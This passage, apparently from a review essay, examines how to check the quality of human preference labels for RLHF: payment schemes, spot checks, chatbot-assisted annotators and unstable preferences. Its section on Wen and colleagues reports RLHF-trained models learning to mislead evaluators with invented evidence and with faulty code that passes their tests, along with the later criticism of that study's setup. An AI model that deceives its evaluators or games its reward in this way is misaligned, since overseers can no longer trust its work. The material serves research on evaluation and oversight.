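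To prove this, suppose that careful judgements and the easy signal follow exactly the same statistical pattern, so annotators agree equally often whichever they use. Payment depends only on the reports, so it must be the same for both. Careful judgement takes effort and the easy signal doesn't, so everyone prefers the easy signal. If people agree more often on the easy signal than on their careful judgements, as with length in the table, its advantage is even larger.

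Under the theorem, annotators can still do best by reading carefully instead of using an easy signal, if careful readers agree strongly enough to make up for the effort. A shortcut also works only if annotators settle on the same one. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on this as mixed, with participants reporting truthfully in several studies and colluding on uninformative answers in another. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the more encouraging studies offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate. Preference labelling usually offers only two answers, and annotators may settle on length as their shortcut without communicating, since it is one of the first things anyone would notice.

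### Occasional trusted checks

Gao and colleagues propose getting a trusted report on some items from someone whose judgement is noisy but unbiased. In their main example, students mark each other's essays and a teaching assistant marks a few as well. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the teaching assistant on those essays and a fixed reward on the rest. A student's reward therefore doesn't depend on what other students do.

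Honest, careful work can then be a dominant strategy, which means that it is each person's best choice whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium, because there is no longer any advantage in coordinating. The share of items to check, *p*, has to satisfy

$$p \times (\text{expected reward for careful work} - \text{expected reward for the best shortcut}) \geq \text{cost of effort}$$

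In the running example, suppose the trusted checker is a careful person with the same 80/20 tendency as the annotators, and the developer scores agreement with the checker as in correlated agreement, at £1 a point. Careful reading then earns an average of £0.18 on a checked item, and picking the longer answer earns nothing. If careful reading costs the annotator the equivalent of £0.02 an item, the developer has to check one item in nine. If the longer answer is the favourite 60% of the time, picking it earns £0.06 on a checked item, and the developer has to check one in six.

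Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction on the other items, instead of paying a flat rate, would not reduce the number of checks needed to make the truthful equilibrium at least as attractive as the alternatives, and could increase it. Their proof covers all the peer-prediction rules they knew of. When everyone else is using the low-effort signal, payments for agreement give each annotator a reason to use it too, so the checks have to outweigh that incentive as well as the effort of evaluating items properly.

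Suppose the developer uses correlated agreement on all the unchecked items, at the same £1 a point, and length is again unrelated to preference. If everyone reads carefully, each annotator earns £0.18 an item for effort worth £0.02. If everyone picks the longer answer, each earns £0.50 on every unchecked item. The developer must check 68% of items before careful reading pays as well as picking the longer answer, compared with 11% when the unchecked items earn a flat rate.

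Gao and colleagues count only the checks and ignore the cost of the rewards. This is reasonable for grades or virtual points but less so for a company that pays its annotators in cash. They report that such a marking system worked well in a large class over three years. This is encouraging, but a teaching assistant's mark is a much more widely accepted standard than anyone's choice between two poems.

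### Who can be the trusted checker

The guarantee requires the trusted report to be unbiased, and whether it is depends on what the developer wants the labels to record. A designer can check labels meant to extend the designers' judgement, but a checker is harder to find when the labels are meant to record a community's preferences. A single expert is unsuitable, because annotators would then earn more by learning the expert's taste. A better choice would be a randomly selected community member whom the developer has good reason to think is careful, for instance because a member of staff sat with them while they read. One such person may have unusual tastes, but a series of them would represent the community without bias.

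This solution becomes expensive when opinion is closely divided. In a population that splits 60/40 on every pair, a careful annotator agrees with a careful checker 52% of the time, which is worth only 0.02 points under the same scoring. At £1 a point, the developer would have to check every item to cover the cost of reading. At £9 a point, checking one item in nine would be enough, but an annotator could then gain or lose £9 on a single check, mostly by luck.

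Random checkers don't help annotators who are always in the minority either. If the same 20% of the population disagrees with the other 80% on every pair, a careful annotator in the minority still averages −0.3 against randomly chosen checkers. The developer could compare minority annotators with checkers who share their tastes, but would first have to identify these annotators without relying on labels that the payment scheme gives them a reason to falsify.

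### How often annotators use chatbots

Annotators have long been able to use length as a shortcut, but a chatbot is a more flexible one because it can give a plausible answer to almost any item and will probably give similar answers to everyone who asks. Researchers estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using language models for a summarising task, but the models and platforms have changed a great deal since.

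*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that, according to internal documents, agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts. The firings are good evidence that some people who train leading models still use chatbots to do it, but they can't show how many do.

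Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting the signs. These are shares of researchers, not workers, so they are weak evidence of how much of any dataset is affected.

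Most of the 44 relied on writing style or unusually fast completion. Neither is much use for preference labels, because a click has no writing style and speed may not be a reliable sign even in surveys. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the rest (a median of about 10 minutes against 6), although the difference was not statistically significant.

Xu and Malkin's survey also tested people's understanding of a paragraph with a multiple-choice question. Three commercial chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. The researchers think that some of the suspected users used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones. Preference labelling consists mostly of clicks, so people who use chatbots for written tasks may guess instead. That would be easier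 to detect, since guesses don't agree with one another.

Xu and Malkin suspected far less AI use on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk, and none among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. A developer who recruits from such a source might have enough annotators using the same shortcut to pass the 26% threshold.

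### Scoring agreement beyond the chatbot's answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, treat chatbot answers as a cheap signal that the developer can also obtain. The developer asks a chatbot to label the items, sorts them by the chatbot's label, *Z*, and applies correlated agreement within each group. For two options the score is

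$$s_i = \mathbb{1}[r_{iq} = r_{jq}] - \mathbb{1}[r_{iq} = r_{jq'}], \qquad Z_q = Z_{q'}$$

Here *q* and *q*′ are different items to which the chatbot gave the same label. If two annotators both copy the chatbot, their labels on *q* will match, but one annotator's label on *q* will also match the other's label on *q*′, so the two terms cancel. Annotators can earn a positive score only by agreeing about something the chatbot's label doesn't already reveal.

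The same method works for length. When the comparison is limited to pairs with the longer answer on the left, annotators who always pick the longer answer choose the left one every time. They therefore always match, both on the same item and across items, and their score falls from 0.5 to 0. Careful annotators still agree on 68% of items and match across items 50% of the time, so they keep their score of 0.18.

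Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose a chatbot gives its usual answer to each item 90% of the time, and its usual answers are unrelated to people's preferences. Two annotators who each consult it separately will agree on 82% of items. When the developer controls for a third consultation, their expected score falls from 0.32 under ordinary correlated agreement to 0.12, which is below the 0.18 that careful annotators get.

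Zhang and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The stronger one holds, up to a small error, for every way an annotator might combine a chatbot's answers with their own, but it requires the developer's sample to account for nearly all the agreement between cheaters and between cheaters and the truth. The weaker one covers only "naive" cheating, where an annotator answers some items carefully and guesses or copies the chatbot on the others. It requires only that, after controlling for *Z*, careful people agree with one another more than chatbots agree with each other or with people.

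They tested these requirements with five language models and two sets of human labels. One contained 3,459 social media comments, each rated by five Mechanical Turk workers for whether it was hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. The stronger requirement generally failed, because even two sets of answers from the same model remained related after the researchers controlled for a third. The weaker requirement generally held when the cheaters and the developer used the same model. On the comparisons, GPT-4 at first agreed with people more closely than two experts agreed with each other, but this reversed once the researchers controlled for a separate set of GPT-4 answers.

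Nobody knows which annotators in a real dataset cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a method scored a randomly chosen original annotator higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% would be no better than guessing. The figures in brackets come from the worst tenth of the mixtures of original annotators and cheaters.

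| Method | Comparing AI answers | Rating toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 65% (40%) | 60% (40%) |
| Correlated agreement | 70% (43%) | 89% (83%) |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 68% (41%) | 85% (79%) |
| Correlated agreement, controlling for GPT-4 | 85% (77%) | 91% (87%) |

Controlling for the chatbot helped most on the preference data. In some mixtures of that data, the other methods did worse than chance, tending to rank cheaters above the original annotators. In most tests, the developer needed chatbot labels for only half of the items to beat ordinary correlated agreement. The older methods worked well when few people used a chatbot or when each cheater used a different one, because the cheaters no longer agreed with each other.

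These are good results for a method that needs no correct answers, but the main test was favourable to it. The developer and the cheaters both used GPT-4, and the cheaters copied its answer on every item. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know which model people are using should calculate the score for each likely model and take the lowest.

The models were also weak by current standards, and the method could fail with better ones. Suppose a chatbot picks the majority's answer 90% of the time, while each careful person picks it 80% of the time. Controlling for the chatbot then removes most of the agreement among careful people. Their score falls to 0.06, while people who copy the chatbot still get 0.12. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI models became much better than people at the task.

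The method also can't reliably catch annotators who read the items and then mix in a chatbot's answers. For example, an annotator might mark a comment as toxic if either they or the chatbot thought so. Zhang and colleagues prove that such mixing can earn more than honest reporting when some agreement between chatbots remains after controlling for *Z*. They suggest that detecting it may require checking many labels against the truth, but they consider it unlikely because it takes more work than copying. Their reasoning is plausible for annotators who want to save effort, but less so for someone who wants to influence the model.

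A developer also has to know which shortcut to control for. If annotators are picking the longer answer and the developer controls for a chatbot that has no preference about length, the annotators still earn 0.5. But controlling for every feature that might be a shortcut can leave careful readers with no reward. Suppose 80% of careful readers prefer the longer answer in every pair because they value the extra detail. Two of them will agree on the same item 68% of the time. Once the developer controls for length, their answers on different items will also match 68% of the time, so their score will be zero, the same as for people who picked the longer answer without reading it.

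## Whether annotators hold the preferences they report

The payment schemes and most of the checks so far assume that an annotator who reads carefully has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. They draw on sixty years of research into how people answer questions. Some people answer without having an opinion, some form one in response to the wording, and some have a firm opinion about something other than what the researcher meant to ask.

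### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers asked the same Americans the same questions about public policy. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had guessed. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and had picked an answer to be polite or to hide their ignorance. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

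Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) explains why Converse didn't think these people had changed their minds. Answers four years apart typically matched as well as answers two years apart, and the overall balance of opinion hardly moved. Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, and their 1958 answers would not help predict their 1960 answers. This prediction was almost exactly right for a question about power and housing, and close for the others.

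This model has the same form as the self-consistency check. If 30% of people hold fixed opinions and 70% guess, 65% will give the same answer twice, because half of the guessers will repeat their answer by chance.

Other researchers interpreted the interviews differently. Pierce and Rose argued in 1974 that people can have a stable attitude and still give varying answers, and Christopher Achen blamed the questions more than the people answering them. Smith thinks people fall on a continuum, from having no idea what a question refers to, through having weak or confused views, to having firm ones. According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), Converse's critics accepted that answers fluctuate greatly, so the dispute was about the cause.

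Changing the form of the question gives more direct evidence of hidden non-attitudes. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an option, the share of people choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that Smith describes, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood on a liberal–conservative scale when that option wasn't offered, and 22.4% said so when it was. Preference forms that force a choice can hide non-attitudes in the same way.

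### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes research suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering rather than report one they already had. The main evidence is that equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers. For example, people offered two gambles may choose the one with the better odds but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. They also make different choices when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the method of asking.

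Developers also collect preferences in different ways. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers for training, while other projects ask for a score for each answer. An annotator might choose poem A over poem B in a direct comparison because A's rhymes stand out next to B's, but give B the higher score when reading each poem alone. Both labels would be careful and honest, and the developer would have to decide which one to use.

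A constructed preference can still be informative. If an annotator chooses poem A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They object to treating guesses, or shifts caused by wording and presentation order, as weak preferences too. The shifts are probably more harmful. Guesses push a reward model towards giving the two poems equal scores, which is about right if nobody prefers either. A shift caused by wording moves the labels in the same direction every time, so collecting more labels won't remove it.

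### Firm preferences about something else

Annotators can read "helpful" differently, and survey research has a similar problem. In Converse's research, candidates for Congress had to say whether segregated schools should receive federal aid. Some said no because they opposed all federal aid to schools, whatever they thought about segregation.

Repeating the question wouldn't have revealed the misreading, because it would have affected both answers. Rewording the question helps only if the new wording happens to rule out the misreading. Asking whether a response "assists the user effectively" leaves as much room for interpretation as asking whether it is helpful.

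To find the problem, a developer needs pairs of answers that the different readings would rank differently. For the user who has lost a job, one answer could explain the benefit rules and the other could offer sympathy. Annotators who read "helpful" differently will divide the same way on every such pair, but agree when one answer is both kinder and better informed. Survey researchers use a formal version of this test, called differential item functioning analysis, to find questions that groups answer differently even though they are otherwise alike on what the survey measures.

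A consistent split could also mean that annotators understand the word the same way but disagree about what the user needs, so the developer should ask some of them how they interpreted it. If they read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. Rewriting won't help if they have different values, and the developer may then want to train models that adapt to different users.

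| What is behind the label | Same item again | Same item in new words | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (non-attitude) | Answer varies at random | Answer varies at random | Repeats on different days, or a "no preference" option |
| Constructed preference | Answer may change as different considerations come to mind | Answer shifts with the wording | Reworded items shown to the same person |
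| Firm preference based on another reading | Same answer | Usually the same answer | Items on which the readings conflict, and interviews |

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful answer would be.

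Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences in each person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include some differences that make sense. PRISM pairs needed only similar prompts, so the answers could differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and in the other 71 the person may have liked one answer more. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Since participants sent only about 27,000 messages, most of these pairs are probably different answers to a single message, which people were supposed to score on their merits. The same problem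 may affect the finding that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of similar pairs.

The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, they judged asking what personal details a school keeps about its students to be more harmful than asking how it records their grades. The 35.7% figure counts people who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher as inconsistent, but a later part of the same paper counts them as consistent. There are 106 such cases across the four pairs, or 44% of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent.

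The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, provide better evidence. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

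Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference, meaning that the person responded to the wording instead of the meaning. That is plausible for a gap of 100 points. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and on average people rated the first reactor request 15 points more harmful than the second, perhaps because maximising power sounded like a more legitimate aim. Two requests about finding weaknesses in an app are harder to explain this way. Their average scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Some people must have scored the first higher and others the second, so the wording didn't affect everyone the same way.

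For a stricter test, the researchers looked for PRISM participants who had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt. They found 44 cases and classified each one after judging the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

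| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the answer | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

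These percentages can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but it is weak evidence because they had used the type of content to help choose the category. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

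Some of the 44 cases may not involve a change over time. After the opening message in a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model at every turn. If the model wrote the same answer twice, the pair would look like a repeat. This seems likely for some of the published examples, which are replies to remarks in the middle of a conversation. One is a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, and it seems unlikely that the same person received exactly the same reply on another day.

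Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50. Participants couldn't see their scores, so the slider probably started at 50 and some people never moved it. If so, some apparent non-attitudes are really missing ratings.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

The most practically important claim is that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

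$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of that person's scores}}$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write each request at eleven levels of harm, then chose prompts from across the range. One set runs from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a guide to selling guns on the black market. An annotator who scores these 5 and 95 has noticed the difference but looks inconsistent, while one who thinks all questions about guns are dangerous and scores both 95 looks perfectly consistent.

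This could also explain why the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, but it could equally be that strict annotators look consistent because they give high scores to everything in a theme. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but they are the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

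There could also be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Dividing by each person's own baseline removes the simplest form of this problem, because a narrow range of scores shrinks both parts of the ratio. But some of the effect can remain. Suppose one person scores three violent requests 60, 75 and 90, and three mild ones 0, 15 and 30. The ratio is 0.18 for each theme. A stricter person adds 40 points to every score but can't go above 100, so all the violent requests get 100. The ratio then falls to 0 for the violent requests and rises to 0.32 for the mild ones. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts, so the ceiling may explain some of the link between strictness and consistency, but it isn't clear how much.

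The 18.6% figure is uncertain. To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Adding the 17 and the 11 gives 18.7%, close to the published figure, but the 11 verdicts changed when the consistent annotators were removed. Unless the analysis left out many prompts, 11.3% looks like the better estimate. A comparison with a randomly chosen half would also help, because removing any half of the annotators will change some verdicts.

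Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting labels in this way improves a reward model.

### Carelessness or instability

Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and that it varied with content and wording. Li and colleagues had included three attention checks and excluded the 8 people who failed any. The remaining 100 rated clearly harmful requests 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 6.6.

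Passing the attention checks is weak evidence that a participant answered carefully. Each of the three checks told participants to choose a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. Someone who moved the slider at random on one item in five would still pass all three about 60% of the time.

The variation with content is more convincing. One of the equivalent pairs asked about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and only 5% of people scored the two questions more than 30 points apart. Random ratings on about 4% of items would be enough to produce this. At that rate, about 4% of people would have shown gaps that large on the reactor pair, but 24.2% did. A constant rate of random rating therefore can't explain both results. However, people may have skimmed the technical prompts more than the simple ones, which would still be inattention.

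*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) offers some evidence against carelessness as the explanation for unstable answers. It analysed 404 people who gave judgements in at least three sessions. Their answers were less stable on scenarios they found difficult, and tended to be less stable when they took longer to decide. Careless people would presumably decide faster. The link with time was modest, however, and doesn't rule out carelessness in some participants.

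A developer who knows only how often an annotator repeats a label can't separate these explanations. In the self-consistency formula, the repeat rate depends on η(1 − δ), where η is the share of items the annotator treats with care and δ is their honest inconsistency. A repeat rate of 90% means that this product is 0.8, which fits either of these annotators:

- **Careless but stable:** takes care on 80% of items and has perfectly stable preferences (η = 0.8, δ = 0).
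- **Careful but unsettled:** takes care on every item but is sometimes inconsistent (η = 1, δ = 0.2).

Repeating more items would make the 90% more precise but would not separate η from δ. Showing each item ten times might not separate them either, because an annotator who clicks at random on one item in five and an annotator who reads everything but has no preference on one item in five will both give fixed answers to 80% of items and random answers to the rest.

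A developer could train or replace a careless annotator, but someone hired to replace a careful annotator with unsettled preferences might be just as unsettled. Paying for repeat agreement would reward both kinds of annotator equally and encourage the careful one to hide their uncertainty by following an arbitrary rule.

To tell the two apart, the developer needs other kinds of data:

| Extra data | Careless but stable | Careful but unsettled |
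|---|---|---|
| Gold questions with certain answers | About 90% correct | Nearly 100% correct |
| Repeats of clear pairs | About 90% the same | Nearly 100% the same |
| Repeats of close pairs | About 90% the same | Well below 90% the same |
| A "no preference" option | Little effect on the repeat rate | Repeat rate rises if the annotator uses it for unsettled items |

The first three rows apply only if annotators take equal care over clear and close pairs. Someone who reads the clear pairs properly but gives up on the close ones would look like a careful annotator without settled preferences. The developer also needs evidence of care on the close pairs, such as whether an annotator spent long enough on them to read both answers.

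The developer could get stronger evidence from an experiment that offers a randomly chosen group of annotators a larger reward for careful work, judged by gold questions that look as difficult as the close pairs. If the group's repeat rate on close pairs rose, carelessness was probably causing some of the inconsistency. If the rate stayed the same, unsettled preferences would be a more likely cause, although the reward might have been too small to change how the annotators worked.

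Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but with 20 repeats, the margin of error for someone who gives the same answer 90% of the time is about 13 percentage points. Twenty repeats are enough to identify an annotator who guesses on every item, but not one who guesses on one item in five.

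## Checks against known answers and later, better-informed judgements

An attentive annotator with settled preferences can still be wrong. A developer can estimate how often by testing annotators on items with known answers, then use the results to decide how far to trust their other judgements. Gold questions are similar, but developers make them easy so that only careless people fail. This test needs items that a careful person might get wrong, such as a medical answer that cites an invented study.

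### From known answers to unknown ones

Suppose the test items show that annotators accept right answers at a rate *t* and wrong answers at a rate *f*. If a share π of a model's new answers are right, the annotators' approval rate, *A*, will be

$$A = \pi t + (1-\pi) f, \quad\text{so}\quad \pi = \frac{A - f}{t - f}$$

If *t* is 80%, *f* is 40% and annotators approve 60% of the new answers, the developer can estimate that half of those answers are right, even though nobody could check them directly.

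The estimate holds only if the reference answers are right, annotators take as much care over ordinary items as over test items, and mistakes in the new answers are as easy to spot as mistakes in the test. The test must also measure the skill the developer needs. Someone who is good at spotting invented studies may not be especially good at judging whether a user who has lost a job needs benefit rules or a plan for the week.

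Accuracy can vary widely even within a single task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%.

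On the other sentences, accuracy works out at about 92% for the AI rater and 82% for people. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would have trusted the AI rater on the sentences where people did better. Using the AI rater's ratings when it was confident and people's ratings otherwise raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. All these figures are calculated by treating the reference labels as correct, although human raters produced those labels too.

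### Errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with added instructions that annotators couldn't see. One instruction was to use an authoritative and persuasive tone, another was to use a cautious and uncertain one, and two more varied how complex the language was.

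Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 texts, while separate groups rated each text's quality and its assertiveness. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The workers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. Tone also changed which texts looked more accurate. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, but the workers found more.

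Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request, and workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factually accurate, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they judge each kind of error.

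Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show which caused the other, since better answers may sound more confident. The main comparison also relies on the researchers' own labels, which they accept are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and a stronger design would have used outside experts who didn't. Still, the result gives developers good reason to include confident wrong answers in any test of annotators, because a test with only cautious answers would underestimate *f* for a model that sounds confident.

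### Wrong answers after RLHF

RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks where the researchers could establish the right answer.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions.

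The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they imitated human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

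| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but the table shows they are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. Overall approval also rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' real accuracy barely improved. In the first reading condition, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

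Evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had good reason to try. On average, they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). A developer who checked only whether evaluators were paying attention would not have found a problem.

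The answers had changed instead. Before training, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Faulty programs also became harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

### A dispute about the training setup

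In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found that the reading model had received only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from these shortened passages. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

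A model in that position can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The reward score also rose, so higher reward no longer came with worse answers. When they went back to the shortened passages with the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as its reward rose.

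Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention it and presented the training as standard practice. The critics also found shortened inputs in about a third of the programming problems, a less severe problem. They reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and didn't repeat the human study.

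Despite the criticism, the experiment still shows that people accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models without becoming less careful. But the criticism makes it poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

The number of wrong answers left also matters. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 72%, and the rate at which people accept its wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of every 100 answers, people would then accept about 20 wrong ones instead of 23. Users would be better off overall, even though annotators had become much worse at spotting mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

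### Whether a model's explanations help

More recent studies test whether annotators judge a model's answers better when the model explains them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material.

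| Material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. This is true of the argument in favour, which led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

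In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is well within the margin of error, and there is no sign that the working helped.

The researchers then used AI raters to compare models on a larger scale. They didn't want a rater to score well just by accepting everything from a model that is usually right, so they sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the working. They then averaged the raters' accuracy across the groups:

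$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

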